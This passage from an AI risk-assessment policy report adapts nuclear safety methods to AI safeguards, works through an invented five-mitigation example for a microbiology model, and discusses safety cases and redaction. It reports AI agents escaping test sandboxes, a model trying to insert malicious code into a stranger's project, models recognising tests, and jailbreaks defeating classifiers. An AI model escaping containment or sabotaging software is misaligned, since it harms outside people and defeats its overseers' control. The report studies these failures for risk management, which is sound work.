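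The criterion doesn't deal well with failures that occur together. NRC's *Item C-13* raises a concern about multiple failures that the criterion can't predict, such as several systems relying on the same sensor, one failure setting off the next, or a single fault disabling several systems at once. Attackers make this problem worse, because someone who gets past a classifier will then look for a way past the monitoring.

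A better version for AI would assume one cause of failure at a time, even if that cause disables several mitigations. The cause might be a bad settings file, a stolen copy of the weights or one determined attacker. This keeps the list of failures to assess short without assuming that mitigations fail independently.

### Accidents outside the boundary

A reactor's designers must also show that it can survive a fixed list of severe accidents, called design-basis accidents. One is a large break in the cooling system combined with the worst single failure of a safety system. The plant must meet the safety criteria in each of these accidents, regardless of the accident's probability. Accidents more extreme than those on the list are called beyond-design-basis accidents.

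The boundary can be in the wrong place. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* recounts that this type of analysis had struggled to predict the sequence of equipment failures and human errors behind the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island. At Fukushima Daiichi in 2011, a tsunami far exceeded what the plant's defences could withstand. The plant had spare backup generators, but the same flood reached most of them, and three reactors melted down.

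Fukushima also shows why assessors need to know how fast the harm grows just outside the boundary. A wave slightly higher than a sea wall might only wet the floor, or it might flood every generator in the basement. Someone assessing an AI model can look for similar jumps in harm by including at least one case just beyond what the mitigations are meant to withstand. For example, if a group with twice the budget of the EU code's standard outside attacker could steal the weights, the assessment should include this case, even if the developer decides not to defend against it.

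The boundary also tends to move in AI. Deploying a classifier gives attackers a reason to develop ways around it, and each new model may be better than the last at getting out of a test environment. In July, agents found their own way out of the OpenAI sandboxes that were supposed to contain them. So an assessor can't assume that containment will hold for a new model just because it held for the old one.

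### Leaving out rare failures

An assessment can leave out rare accidents if everyone agrees on the probability below which they can be ignored. The US Department of Energy sorts accidents into bands by how often they should happen, and the lowest band is less than once in a million years. According to Ziosi and colleagues, the UK's nuclear regulator treats a yearly risk of death from a plant as unacceptable above one in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below one in a million.

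AI developers don't have the evidence to use such low cut-offs. The 3/*n* bound for failed attacks also applies to years of operation, so five years without a random failure show only that its rate is probably below 0.6 a year. Showing that the rate is below one in a million a year would take three million years. Engineers can support lower figures by combining the known failure rates of components, but the failure rates of AI safeguards are rarely known.

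The chance of a deliberate failure is harder to estimate. The chance of a theft, for example, depends on who wants the model and what else they could steal, and both can change within weeks. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* notes that attackers learn from their failures. Failed attempts can therefore make the next one more likely to succeed, so a long run of failed attacks is less reassuring than a long run without an accidental failure, such as a pipe breaking.

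An assessor can also easily get around a cut-off, even by accident, by splitting one failure into many variants. Suppose an assessor divides weight theft into 1,000 variants by thief and method, each with a probability of one in two million a year. Every variant is below a cut-off of one in a million, but their total probability is about one in 2,000. Any cut-off should therefore apply to the total probability of all causes that lead to the same state.

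### What "reasonably foreseeable" means

Product safety rules use a test that doesn't require estimating how many people will misuse a product. ISO/IEC's Guide 51 defines reasonably foreseeable misuse as use that the supplier didn't intend but that can result from readily predictable human behaviour. A chair maker, for instance, has to expect people to stand on the seat, even if the instructions forbid it.

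The EU's AI Act similarly defines reasonably foreseeable misuse as use outside a system's intended purpose that may result from reasonably foreseeable human behaviour or from interaction with other systems, including other AI. Providers of high-risk systems, such as systems that screen job applicants, must evaluate the risks of such misuse. For general-purpose models, the Act's definition of systemic risk includes reasonably foreseeable negative effects on public health and safety.

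Under either definition, an attempted jailbreak is clearly foreseeable, because people have tried to jailbreak every prominent model. A misconfigured classifier fits less well, because the mistake is the developer's and doesn't depend on how people use the product. Guide 51's account of risk assessment covers this case better, since it also includes reasonably foreseeable hazardous events. The EU code's requirement to state the foreseeable conditions that would undo the case for release fits better still. Ziosi and colleagues find that most organisations don't list misuse scenarios systematically, so many foreseeable failures may never reach an assessor.

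Neither definition settles whether a failure at one developer becomes foreseeable for all of them. There is a good argument that it does, at least once the developer publishes what happened. The test is what a developer could reasonably have foreseen, so a company shouldn't be able to escape it by not reading its competitors' incident reports. Ziosi and colleagues note that standards for AI risk management already recommend incident reports on similar systems as a source. Anthropic used one this way when OpenAI's disclosure led it to search its own records.

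A developer could object that a failure elsewhere isn't relevant because its own systems are different. Whether that objection holds depends on how generally the assessor describes the failure. "Agents escaped through OpenAI's package service" would apply to almost no other developer. "A safeguard failed" would make every failure foreseeable and give no guidance. "Agents got out through a service that the developer had allowed them to use" is specific enough for other companies to check their own test environments for it. If the published account is too vague for such a check, it is unfair to expect other companies to have learned much from it.

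A failure can also be foreseeable before it has happened to anyone. The theft of a frontier model's weights is one example, because the EU code and the companies' own frameworks already require defences against it. The lack of a known precedent is a weak reason to leave a failure out of the assessment, because the public record of incidents is very incomplete.

### Criteria for selecting failures

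Six questions can help an assessor choose from a long list of foreseeable failures:

- Has it happened to a similar system?
- Does the argument that the model is safe depend on this mitigation?
- Could one cause disable several mitigations?
- Could the failure go unnoticed?
- Could someone, or the model, cause it deliberately?
- Is the damage impossible to reverse, as with stolen weights?

One test of these criteria is whether they would have picked out the failures of 2025 and 2026 in advance. Each case meets at least two of them. The gap in Anthropic's biological classifiers had a common cause and went unnoticed. The July escape through OpenAI's package service had a precedent, and the agents caused it deliberately. Anthropic's hacking tests depended largely on one layer of protection, and nobody noticed when it was missing. The contractors who got a key to Mythos Preview did so deliberately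 and went unnoticed for weeks.

This test is too easy, however, because anyone choosing criteria today already knows about these cases. A fairer test would apply the criteria to failures that happen after an assessor has fixed the list. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) recommends hazard logs, which engineers in other industries use to track the hazards they must control. A dated log of the failures an assessor considered and dropped would let reviewers check later how well the criteria worked.

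The criteria also select too many failures if one "yes" is enough. Someone could attack almost any mitigation deliberately, so the fifth question alone would keep nearly the whole list. It works better to ask first whether keeping the risk acceptable depends on the mitigation. If the risk would stay acceptable during a failure, even if the same cause also disabled other mitigations, the assessor can usually drop that failure. The other questions then help decide which remaining failures need their own estimate.

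Feakins and colleagues point out that it is unclear which hazardous events a frontier AI developer should include, and who should decide. The people who built a mitigation know it best but may not look hard for ways it could fail. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* cites the safety engineer Nancy Leveson's criticism that people who write safety cases tend to look for evidence that a system is safe, when they should instead try to show that it is unsafe. A developer could therefore let outsiders or a separate internal team add to the list of failures to assess, and require a written reason before anyone removes one.

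### A worked example with five mitigations

Suppose the microbiology model from the start of the report has five mitigations. As before, its unmitigated risk is 0.16 events a year and the acceptable limit is 0.002. All the figures are invented. Refusal training lets 50% of serious attempts through, the classifier 5%, account monitoring 20% and identity checks 40%. The fifth mitigation is weight security. If someone steals and publishes the weights, none of the other four protects the published copy.

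The residual risk is 0.16 × 0.5 × 0.05 × 0.2 × 0.4, or 0.00032 events a year. This assumes that each layer stops the same share of attempts regardless of the other layers, which a real assessor would have to test.

Of the 32 states, 27 have a risk above the limit, but the assessor doesn't need to study all of them. Most are worse versions of a smaller combination that already exceeds the limit. Engineers call the smallest such combinations minimal cut sets, and there are only four here:

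- weight security
- the classifier
- monitoring and refusal training
- monitoring and identity checks

The assessor can now look for possible causes of each failure. The table gives the decisions for 13 candidate failures. The risk figures are total yearly rates while the failure lasts. Figures for a single route assume that attackers find it.

| Candidate failure | Total risk during the failure (events a year) | Decision | Reason |
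|---|---|---|---|
| Someone steals and publishes the weights | 0.16 | Keep | Nobody can reverse it |
| A bad settings file disables the classifier and monitoring | 0.032 | Keep | One cause disables two mitigations |
| A universal jailbreak gets past refusals and the classifier | 0.0128 | Keep | Attackers look for one, and it has happened elsewhere |
| The classifier doesn't run on one route to the model | 0.0064 | Keep | It could go unnoticed for months, as it has elsewhere |
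| An attacker takes over a vetted biologist's account | 0.004 | Keep | It defeats identity checks and makes dangerous questions look normal to monitoring |
| An employee publishes the weights by accident | 0.16 | Group with theft | The result is the same |
| Monitoring goes down alone | 0.0016 | Group with the settings file | The settings failure is worse and includes it |
| Attackers gradually get better at evading the classifier | Up to 0.0064 | Group with the jailbreak | The jailbreak is worse |
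| A prompt gets past refusal training alone | 0.00064 | Group with the jailbreak | The jailbreak is worse |
| Refusals and monitoring fail separately at the same time | 0.0032 | Drop as a separate case | The assessor found no shared cause, and the averaged risk still includes it |
| Identity checks fail alone | 0.0008 | Drop | The risk stays well below the limit |
| The classifier's server goes down | None | Drop | Tests show that the model stops answering |
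| The data centre loses power | None | Drop | The model stops too |

Five failures need their own estimates. Ranking failures one at a time would have missed the vetted account, because identity checks and monitoring each seem dispensable when considered alone. The vetted account matters only because one attacker can defeat both.

When an assessor groups failures together, they can estimate the harm from the most severe failure in the group, but they have to add up the probabilities of all the failures in it. For example, if a model's weights have a 1% chance of being stolen each year and a 0.5% chance of being published by accident, the chance that they get out is about 1.5% a year.

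The grouping can also stop being valid after a repair. If the developer gives the classifier and monitoring separate settings files, the combined failure becomes much less likely, but monitoring can still fail on its own. The risk from that failure is 0.0016, close enough to the limit that 30% more attempts would push it over. The assessor would then have to consider the monitoring failure separately.

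Some failures were dropped based on assumptions that the developer has to keep checking. The classifier outage is harmless only as long as the model stops answering during it. A software update could accidentally change this, so the developer should repeat the test after each update and put the failure back on the list if the model keeps answering.

### Does the list ever end?

*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* says that foreseeing every sequence of events is very difficult for a general-purpose technology, and concludes that assessors have to prioritise. A classifier can stop working for countless reasons, but the four hosted mitigations will still be in one of 16 combinations of working and failed. Assessors can therefore stop looking for new causes of failure once the ones they find keep leading to states that the assessment already covers. After that point, finding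 more causes can improve the estimates of likelihood but is unlikely to add a new case.

An assessor can estimate the harm from losing a classifier without knowing why it might be lost, just as nuclear contractors first analyse accidents without controls. The assessor can then add some probability for causes nobody has identified. This partly answers the objection that the worst failures are the ones nobody has thought of.

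Comparing two independent lists of failures gives a rough estimate of how many are missing from both. Suppose one team uses FMEA and finds 20 failures, another uses STPA and finds 15, and 12 are on both lists. The first team found 80% of the failures that the second did. If it also found 80% of all the failures, there are 25 in total. Together the teams have found 23, so about two are missing. Teams with similar training would probably miss the same failures, in which case the total is higher than this estimate.

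Some unknown failures would still fall outside all 32 states. The model might have dangerous abilities that the tests never revealed, so that even the unmitigated estimate is too low. A mitigation might create a new route to harm, as when an attacker steals the developer's monitoring logs. The developer might also be relying on a protection it never listed. When Mythos 5 tried to add malicious code to a stranger's software project, the last barrier was the maintainer's refusal, and no assessor would have counted the maintainer as a mitigation. Assessors can look for such protections by asking what stopped the harm in each near miss and whether the developer controls it.

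## How to present the estimates in a report

The sample report entry below covers one risk scenario, in which someone with an undergraduate's background uses the microbiology model to cause a disaster with a known pathogen. The central estimates and the limit of 0.002 events a year come from the invented example with five mitigations. The evidence, detection times and responses are invented too.

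| Case | Added risk while it lasts, in events a year (range) | Evidence | Confidence | Expected time to detection | Planned response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmitigated risk: no mitigations | 0.16 (0.04 to 0.64) | Laboratory trial of a version that never refuses; expert estimates of attempts | Medium | Does not apply | Never release the model in this state |
| Residual risk: all five mitigations work | 0.00032 (0.000005 to 0.02) | Attacks on the complete system | Medium | Does not apply | Repeat the attacks every six months |
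| Failure: the weights get out through theft or accident (1.5% chance a year) | 0.16 (0.04 to 0.64) | As for unmitigated risk; security review | Medium | Perhaps never | Tell the authorities; nobody can recall the copies |
| Failure: a bad settings file disables the classifier and monitoring (1% of the time) | 0.032 (0.002 to 0.5) | Attacks with both switched off | Medium | 3.5 days on average, from weekly test requests | Stop the model until both work |
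| Failure: a universal jailbreak gets past refusals and the classifier (likelihood unknown) | 0.0128 (0.0008 to 0.2) | Attacks with both switched off | Low | 30 days, from bug reports and monitoring | Block it and search the logs for earlier use |
| Failure: the classifier doesn't run on one route (likelihood unknown) | 0.0064 (0.0002 to 0.2) | Attacks with the classifier off | Low | 3.5 days on listed routes; months on others | Close the route and screen its past traffic |
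| Failure: an attacker takes over a vetted biologist's account (likelihood unknown) | 0.004 (0.0003 to 0.06) | Simulated takeovers | Low | 14 days, from account reviews | Suspend the account and recheck similar ones |
| Failure: a reseller's own filters don't work | Not assessed; at most the unmitigated risk | None, because the reseller refused tests | None | Unknown | End the reseller's access unless it allows tests within 30 days |

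The ranges show how the estimates change if every input is half or double its central value. Confidence is how sure the assessors are that the true figure lies within the range. No row has higher confidence than the unmitigated estimate, because all the other estimates depend on it.

The entry should also include a judgment of whether the risk is acceptable. The residual risk is about a sixth of the limit, but the top of its range is ten times the limit, so the developer hasn't yet shown that the risk is acceptable even when all the mitigations work. Weight security is a bigger problem, and the developer should improve it first. After a year, there is a 1.5% chance that the weights have already leaked, which adds 0.0024 events a year to the averaged risk, more than the whole limit.

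The detection times help show how much harm each failure could do. A bad settings file that the developer finds in 3.5 days adds about 0.0003 events. If it went unnoticed for eleven months, as the gap in Anthropic's classifiers did, it would add about 0.03. A jailbreak that lasts 30 days adds about 0.001 events, half the yearly limit.

### Choices behind the entry

The entry uses numbers because a single word can't show whether the central estimate has moved or the uncertainty has grown. When Anthropic raised its misalignment rating from "very low" to "low", it explained that it had become less certain after incidents in cyber tests. The Next Web reports that senior people at the company disagreed about the change. If the rating had been a range, Anthropic could have raised the upper end and left the central estimate unchanged. Words can still help in a summary if the report defines each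 one as a numerical band.

Evidence and confidence have their own columns because a conclusion can be right even if the report gives poor evidence for it. METR agreed that there was very little risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research, but it relied partly on evidence that emerged after the model's release, including its own tests. Based only on Anthropic's original report, METR would probably have disagreed. METR found that a survey of how staff used the model provided little evidence, partly because the sample was small and the questions weren't detailed enough.

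Anthropic's summary of that survey also counted a missing answer as a negative one. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), which took planned corrections into account, raised no remaining objection to how Anthropic presented the evidence. Readers may similarly mistake a blank cell in a risk table for a zero. The reseller's row therefore reads "not assessed", gives the reason, and uses the unmitigated risk as an upper bound.

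The entry gives both a central estimate and a worst case. If it gave only the worst case, every hosted model would look unprotected, because stolen weights bring the risk back to roughly the unmitigated level. Extreme harms make this problem worse because, as Feakins and colleagues point out, if a model has even a negligible chance of causing an existential catastrophe, the seemingly infinite severity overwhelms the rest of the calculation. They suggest the British principle of reducing risk until it is "as low as reasonably practicable", meaning that further reductions would cost grossly more than they are worth. This can help a developer decide when to stop adding mitigations, but readers still need to know how much risk is left.

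All the figures are for absolute risk, so they don't become smaller because another company's model is just as dangerous. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) similarly commits the company to acknowledging significant absolute risks even when its marginal contribution is limited. If the absolute risk across the industry is high and Anthropic relies partly on marginal risk to justify going ahead, it must compare its models and mitigations with its competitors'. If that reasoning plays a major role, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate governance body, must approve the report. A marginal estimate in the specimen would go on its own line, with the name of the rival model and the date of the comparison.

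An overall rating is useful for a quick decision, but it can't be lower than the rating of any of its parts. thezvi notes that Anthropic rated the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment as "low" in August, which would have ruled out an overall rating of "very low" regardless of the other arguments. Readers can check this only if the report also gives the separate ratings.

### Turning the entry into a safety case

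A safety case can present the same estimates as part of an argument that the model is safe enough to release. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) argues that safety cases may be useful to governments and to companies that regulate themselves. *Frontier Mitigations* (Frontier Model Forum, 2025) reports that some developers have begun to explore documents of this kind for their mitigation tests.

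For the microbiology model, the main claim would be that its release adds fewer than 0.002 disasters a year. Supporting claims would cover how much the unprotected model helps, how many attempts each mitigation stops, and whether the mitigations fail independently. Each failure case challenges one or more of these claims. For example, the bad settings file contradicts the claim that the mitigations fail independently. The developer could respond by giving the two systems separate files, by showing that the main claim holds even if they fail together, or by admitting that it has no answer yet.

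This format shows which conclusions depend on each other more clearly than a table does. According to thezvi, Anthropic concedes in its August report that many of its other claims would fail if its models had strong covert capabilities. A table that rated each claim separately could hide this dependence.

Feakins and colleagues argue that AI developers have adopted the idea of a safety case without much of the engineering practice behind it. In many AI safety cases, developers focus on release and argue that the model is safe because tests haven't found a serious problem. Aerospace engineers also test their systems, but they rely on safety decisions made throughout development. Feakins and colleagues want AI developers to do the same by starting the safety case when development begins and maintaining it until they retire the system.

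Under the proposal, developers would identify hazards, eliminate the ones they can, reduce the others and document what they did about the remaining risk. A "risk owner" would then either accept that risk or put more resources into reducing it. An example diagram of the argument has the goal that the system doesn't lead to catastrophe at the top. Two hazardous events appear below it: a model that deceives its developers and a model that helps people make weapons. Each event has controls for development, deployment and the period afterwards, with evidence for each control.

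The risk owner would be a good addition to the specimen, because a planned response is little use if nobody has authority to carry it out. But the proposal doesn't estimate the risk when a control fails. In its weapons example, the developer trains the model on human ratings and then adds deliberative alignment, which trains it to reason about safety rules before answering. Both are training methods, so they might fail for the same reason. An assessor would still have to add that failure as a challenge.

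### Can a safety case avoid confirmation bias?

The engineer Nancy Leveson criticised safety cases well before AI developers adopted them, for instance in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011). *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (Hawkins, 2025) lists her objections, starting with confirmation bias, which here means looking only for evidence that a system is safe.

Haddon-Cave (2017), a judge, reviewed the safety case for the Nimrod, a British military aircraft. He found that its lengthy paperwork called the aircraft safe "when manifestly it was not" and missed obvious risks. He recommended renaming safety cases "Risk Cases". Feakins and colleagues report that Britain's Ministry of Defence has since considered and rejected risk cases.

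A new name probably wouldn't have been enough. Hobbs (2015), in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, says research has shown that it is extremely difficult, or even impossible, to write a safety case free of confirmation bias. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins (2020) also take the objection seriously, but they reject the criticism that engineers only write safety cases at the end of development. That defence is weaker for AI, because many AI safety cases include little about what happened before release, according to the 2026 proposal that Habli co-wrote.

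Leveson also wrote that some industries with safety cases, such as offshore oil, had much higher accident rates. In a review of *The use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation*, Wilkinson calls this a "bold statement". Offshore drilling might be dangerous with or without safety cases, so the comparison alone can't show that safety cases cause accidents.

Failure cases can reduce confirmation bias if someone other than the author chooses them and the author can't remove them. But the author could still include every case and give each one an estimate that is too low. A reviewer should therefore recalculate at least the estimates that determine whether the developer can release the model. In the specimen, these would include the 1.5% chance that the weights get out.

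### When the estimates stop being valid

Each entry should list the events that would invalidate its estimates. An event may affect the whole entry or only a few rows.

| Event | Estimates that no longer hold | What to use until the update |
|---|---|---|
| New tests show that the model helps attackers more than expected | All of them | No estimate; pause any wider release |
| Someone finds a working universal jailbreak | Residual risk | The jailbreak row |
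| The weights get out | Residual risk and the smaller failure cases | The row for the weights |
| The developer adds tools or opens the model to many more users | All of them, because the model's help and the number of attempts may change | The old estimates, but only if the developer postpones the change |
| An update changes how the mitigations connect | Any row that assumes they fail separately | The worst combination that the update makes possible |
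| A rival withdraws a comparable model | Marginal risk only | The absolute estimates |

The developer has to be able to notice the event. "More people want to attack us" is a poor condition because nobody can count them. "The number of accounts we close for biological misuse doubles in three months" is less direct, but staff can check it.

Anthropic's policy commits it to publishing an extra analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than those it has already analysed. It must also publish one within 30 days of determining that an internal model could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research. Changes to mitigations can generally wait for the next Risk Report, which may be six months away.

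That wait can leave an outdated rating in place. The gap in Anthropic's biological classifiers ended in April 2026, but the company didn't publish its correction until August. The Next Web reports that Anthropic has raised its rating of the risk its models posed in February from "very low" to "low". The February report hadn't considered the affected platforms. If discovering an unscreened route had automatically voided the rating, readers could have learned months earlier not to rely on it.

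Anthropic's risk report on Mythos Preview includes a section on observations that could change the assessment. Anthropic's August report also lists limitations, such as that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes. A developer can turn a limitation like this into a measurable condition. For example, the alignment estimate could be treated as invalid if a model behaves worse in a set of real tasks than in matching tests by more than a stated amount.

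### Would publication help attackers?

The specimen would help an attacker because it shows that one settings file controls two safeguards and that the developer checks them only once a week. In the public version, the developer could instead write that "one internal fault can disable two safeguards", keep the risk estimate and mark what it removed. Regulators and auditors would receive the full row.

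Anthropic already publishes redacted reports. For its pilot risk report (Anthropic, 2025), it gave METR and an internal Stress-Testing Team the full text and asked both whether the redactions were appropriate. In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic withheld an entire appendix, including its title, but left a line in the contents showing that the appendix existed. METR (2026) also assessed the redactions when it reviewed the report on sabotage risk from Opus 4.6.

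Under its current policy, Anthropic discloses each redaction and aims to give a brief reason, such as a legal duty, a commercial secret, public safety or privacy. In a full external review, the reviewer considers how much was redacted and why, how the redactions balance the company's interests against the public's, and whether they affect any disagreement about the conclusions.

Sato, who works at METR, listed what METR had removed from a review involving OpenAI, including details of an "assurance checklist", some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and context about an interim report. According to Sato, none of the redactions affected the conclusions or tone. Readers can learn from a list like this what kind of evidence is missing, without the evidence itself being revealed.

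Redaction can still go too far, so developers should try rewording a passage before they remove it. When Mythos 5 checked the August report against internal records, it objected that Anthropic had entirely removed one of the incidents most informative about alignment. It suggested including an account of the incident without the sensitive details. Anthropic called the model's criticisms fair, according to The Next Web, but published the report without such an account.

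Outside checks on redactions are also limited. Anthropic has to get a full external review only if a model crosses its threshold for automated AI research and the redactions prevent readers from meaningfully assessing the conclusions. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis from the Centre for the Governance of AI, calls the capability condition "a very high bar". Anthropic's leaders or governance bodies decide whether the redactions are that extensive. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can request a review in other cases, but hadn't done so for the August report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review by Jurkovic and colleagues, who expect different terms in future. It would be safer to let an auditor see every removed passage and say publicly whether any changes the conclusion.

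### Alarm, lawsuits and the cost of candour

Another objection is that readers may panic about an unmitigated risk that nobody currently faces. Headlines can simplify a risk report. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) led with the increase, although the article also said Anthropic still considered the most serious risks low. The Next Web argued that most coverage had focused on the misalignment rating and overlooked the more serious gap in the biological classifiers.

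A developer can reduce the chance of misunderstanding by giving the estimates together. For the specimen, it could write that the model would add about one disaster every six years with no safeguards and one every 3,000 years with all of them working. It should add that the second figure could be as bad as one every 50 years. Leaving out the unmitigated risk would hide how much depends on the safeguards, though it would avoid an alarming headline. People can also face close to the unmitigated risk if the model's weights are leaked or stolen.

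Developers may also worry that a written failure case could be used against them in court. If a developer writes that its classifier might not run on some routes for months, a claimant could use this to show that the developer foresaw the failure. The concern is realistic, since AI companies already face lawsuits over loss of control (Hiscott and Hendrycks, *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public*, 2026).

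But staying silent may not protect the developer much, because a claimant could argue that the developer should have foreseen the failure anyway. A record of sensible tests and a prompt response might even help its defence, though it is uncertain how courts would weigh such a record. Lawmakers could limit the use of the estimates as evidence while keeping developers liable for ignoring the risks those estimates describe.

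The hardest objection to answer is that honest developers may look more dangerous than secretive ones. The Next Web notes that no rival has published anything comparable to Anthropic's account of its failed safeguards. Anthropic says it disclosed the failures partly to encourage other developers to look for the same gaps, but its competitors can look for them privately and avoid the bad publicity.

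The size of this penalty is unclear. The day before Anthropic's stock market listing in November 2026, a public statement that now has more than 1,000 signatories criticised the company's risk-taking. Hiscott and Hendrycks report that the listing still raised a record of more than $81 billion. The critics may have been reacting to the risks themselves rather than to Anthropic's openness about them. Candour can also earn trust. thezvi had expected mistakes at least as bad as those in the August report, but hadn't expected Anthropic to disclose them all, and his opinion of the company improved moderately.

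Requiring every developer to publish the same kind of entry would remove much of the advantage of withholding information. The EU's AI Office will already receive full reports from the companies that signed the code, so it could check that their public versions are comparable. But CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that signatories must publish summaries only for models that could pose more risk than those already on the EU market, so what the public knows could still depend largely on what each developer chooses to disclose.
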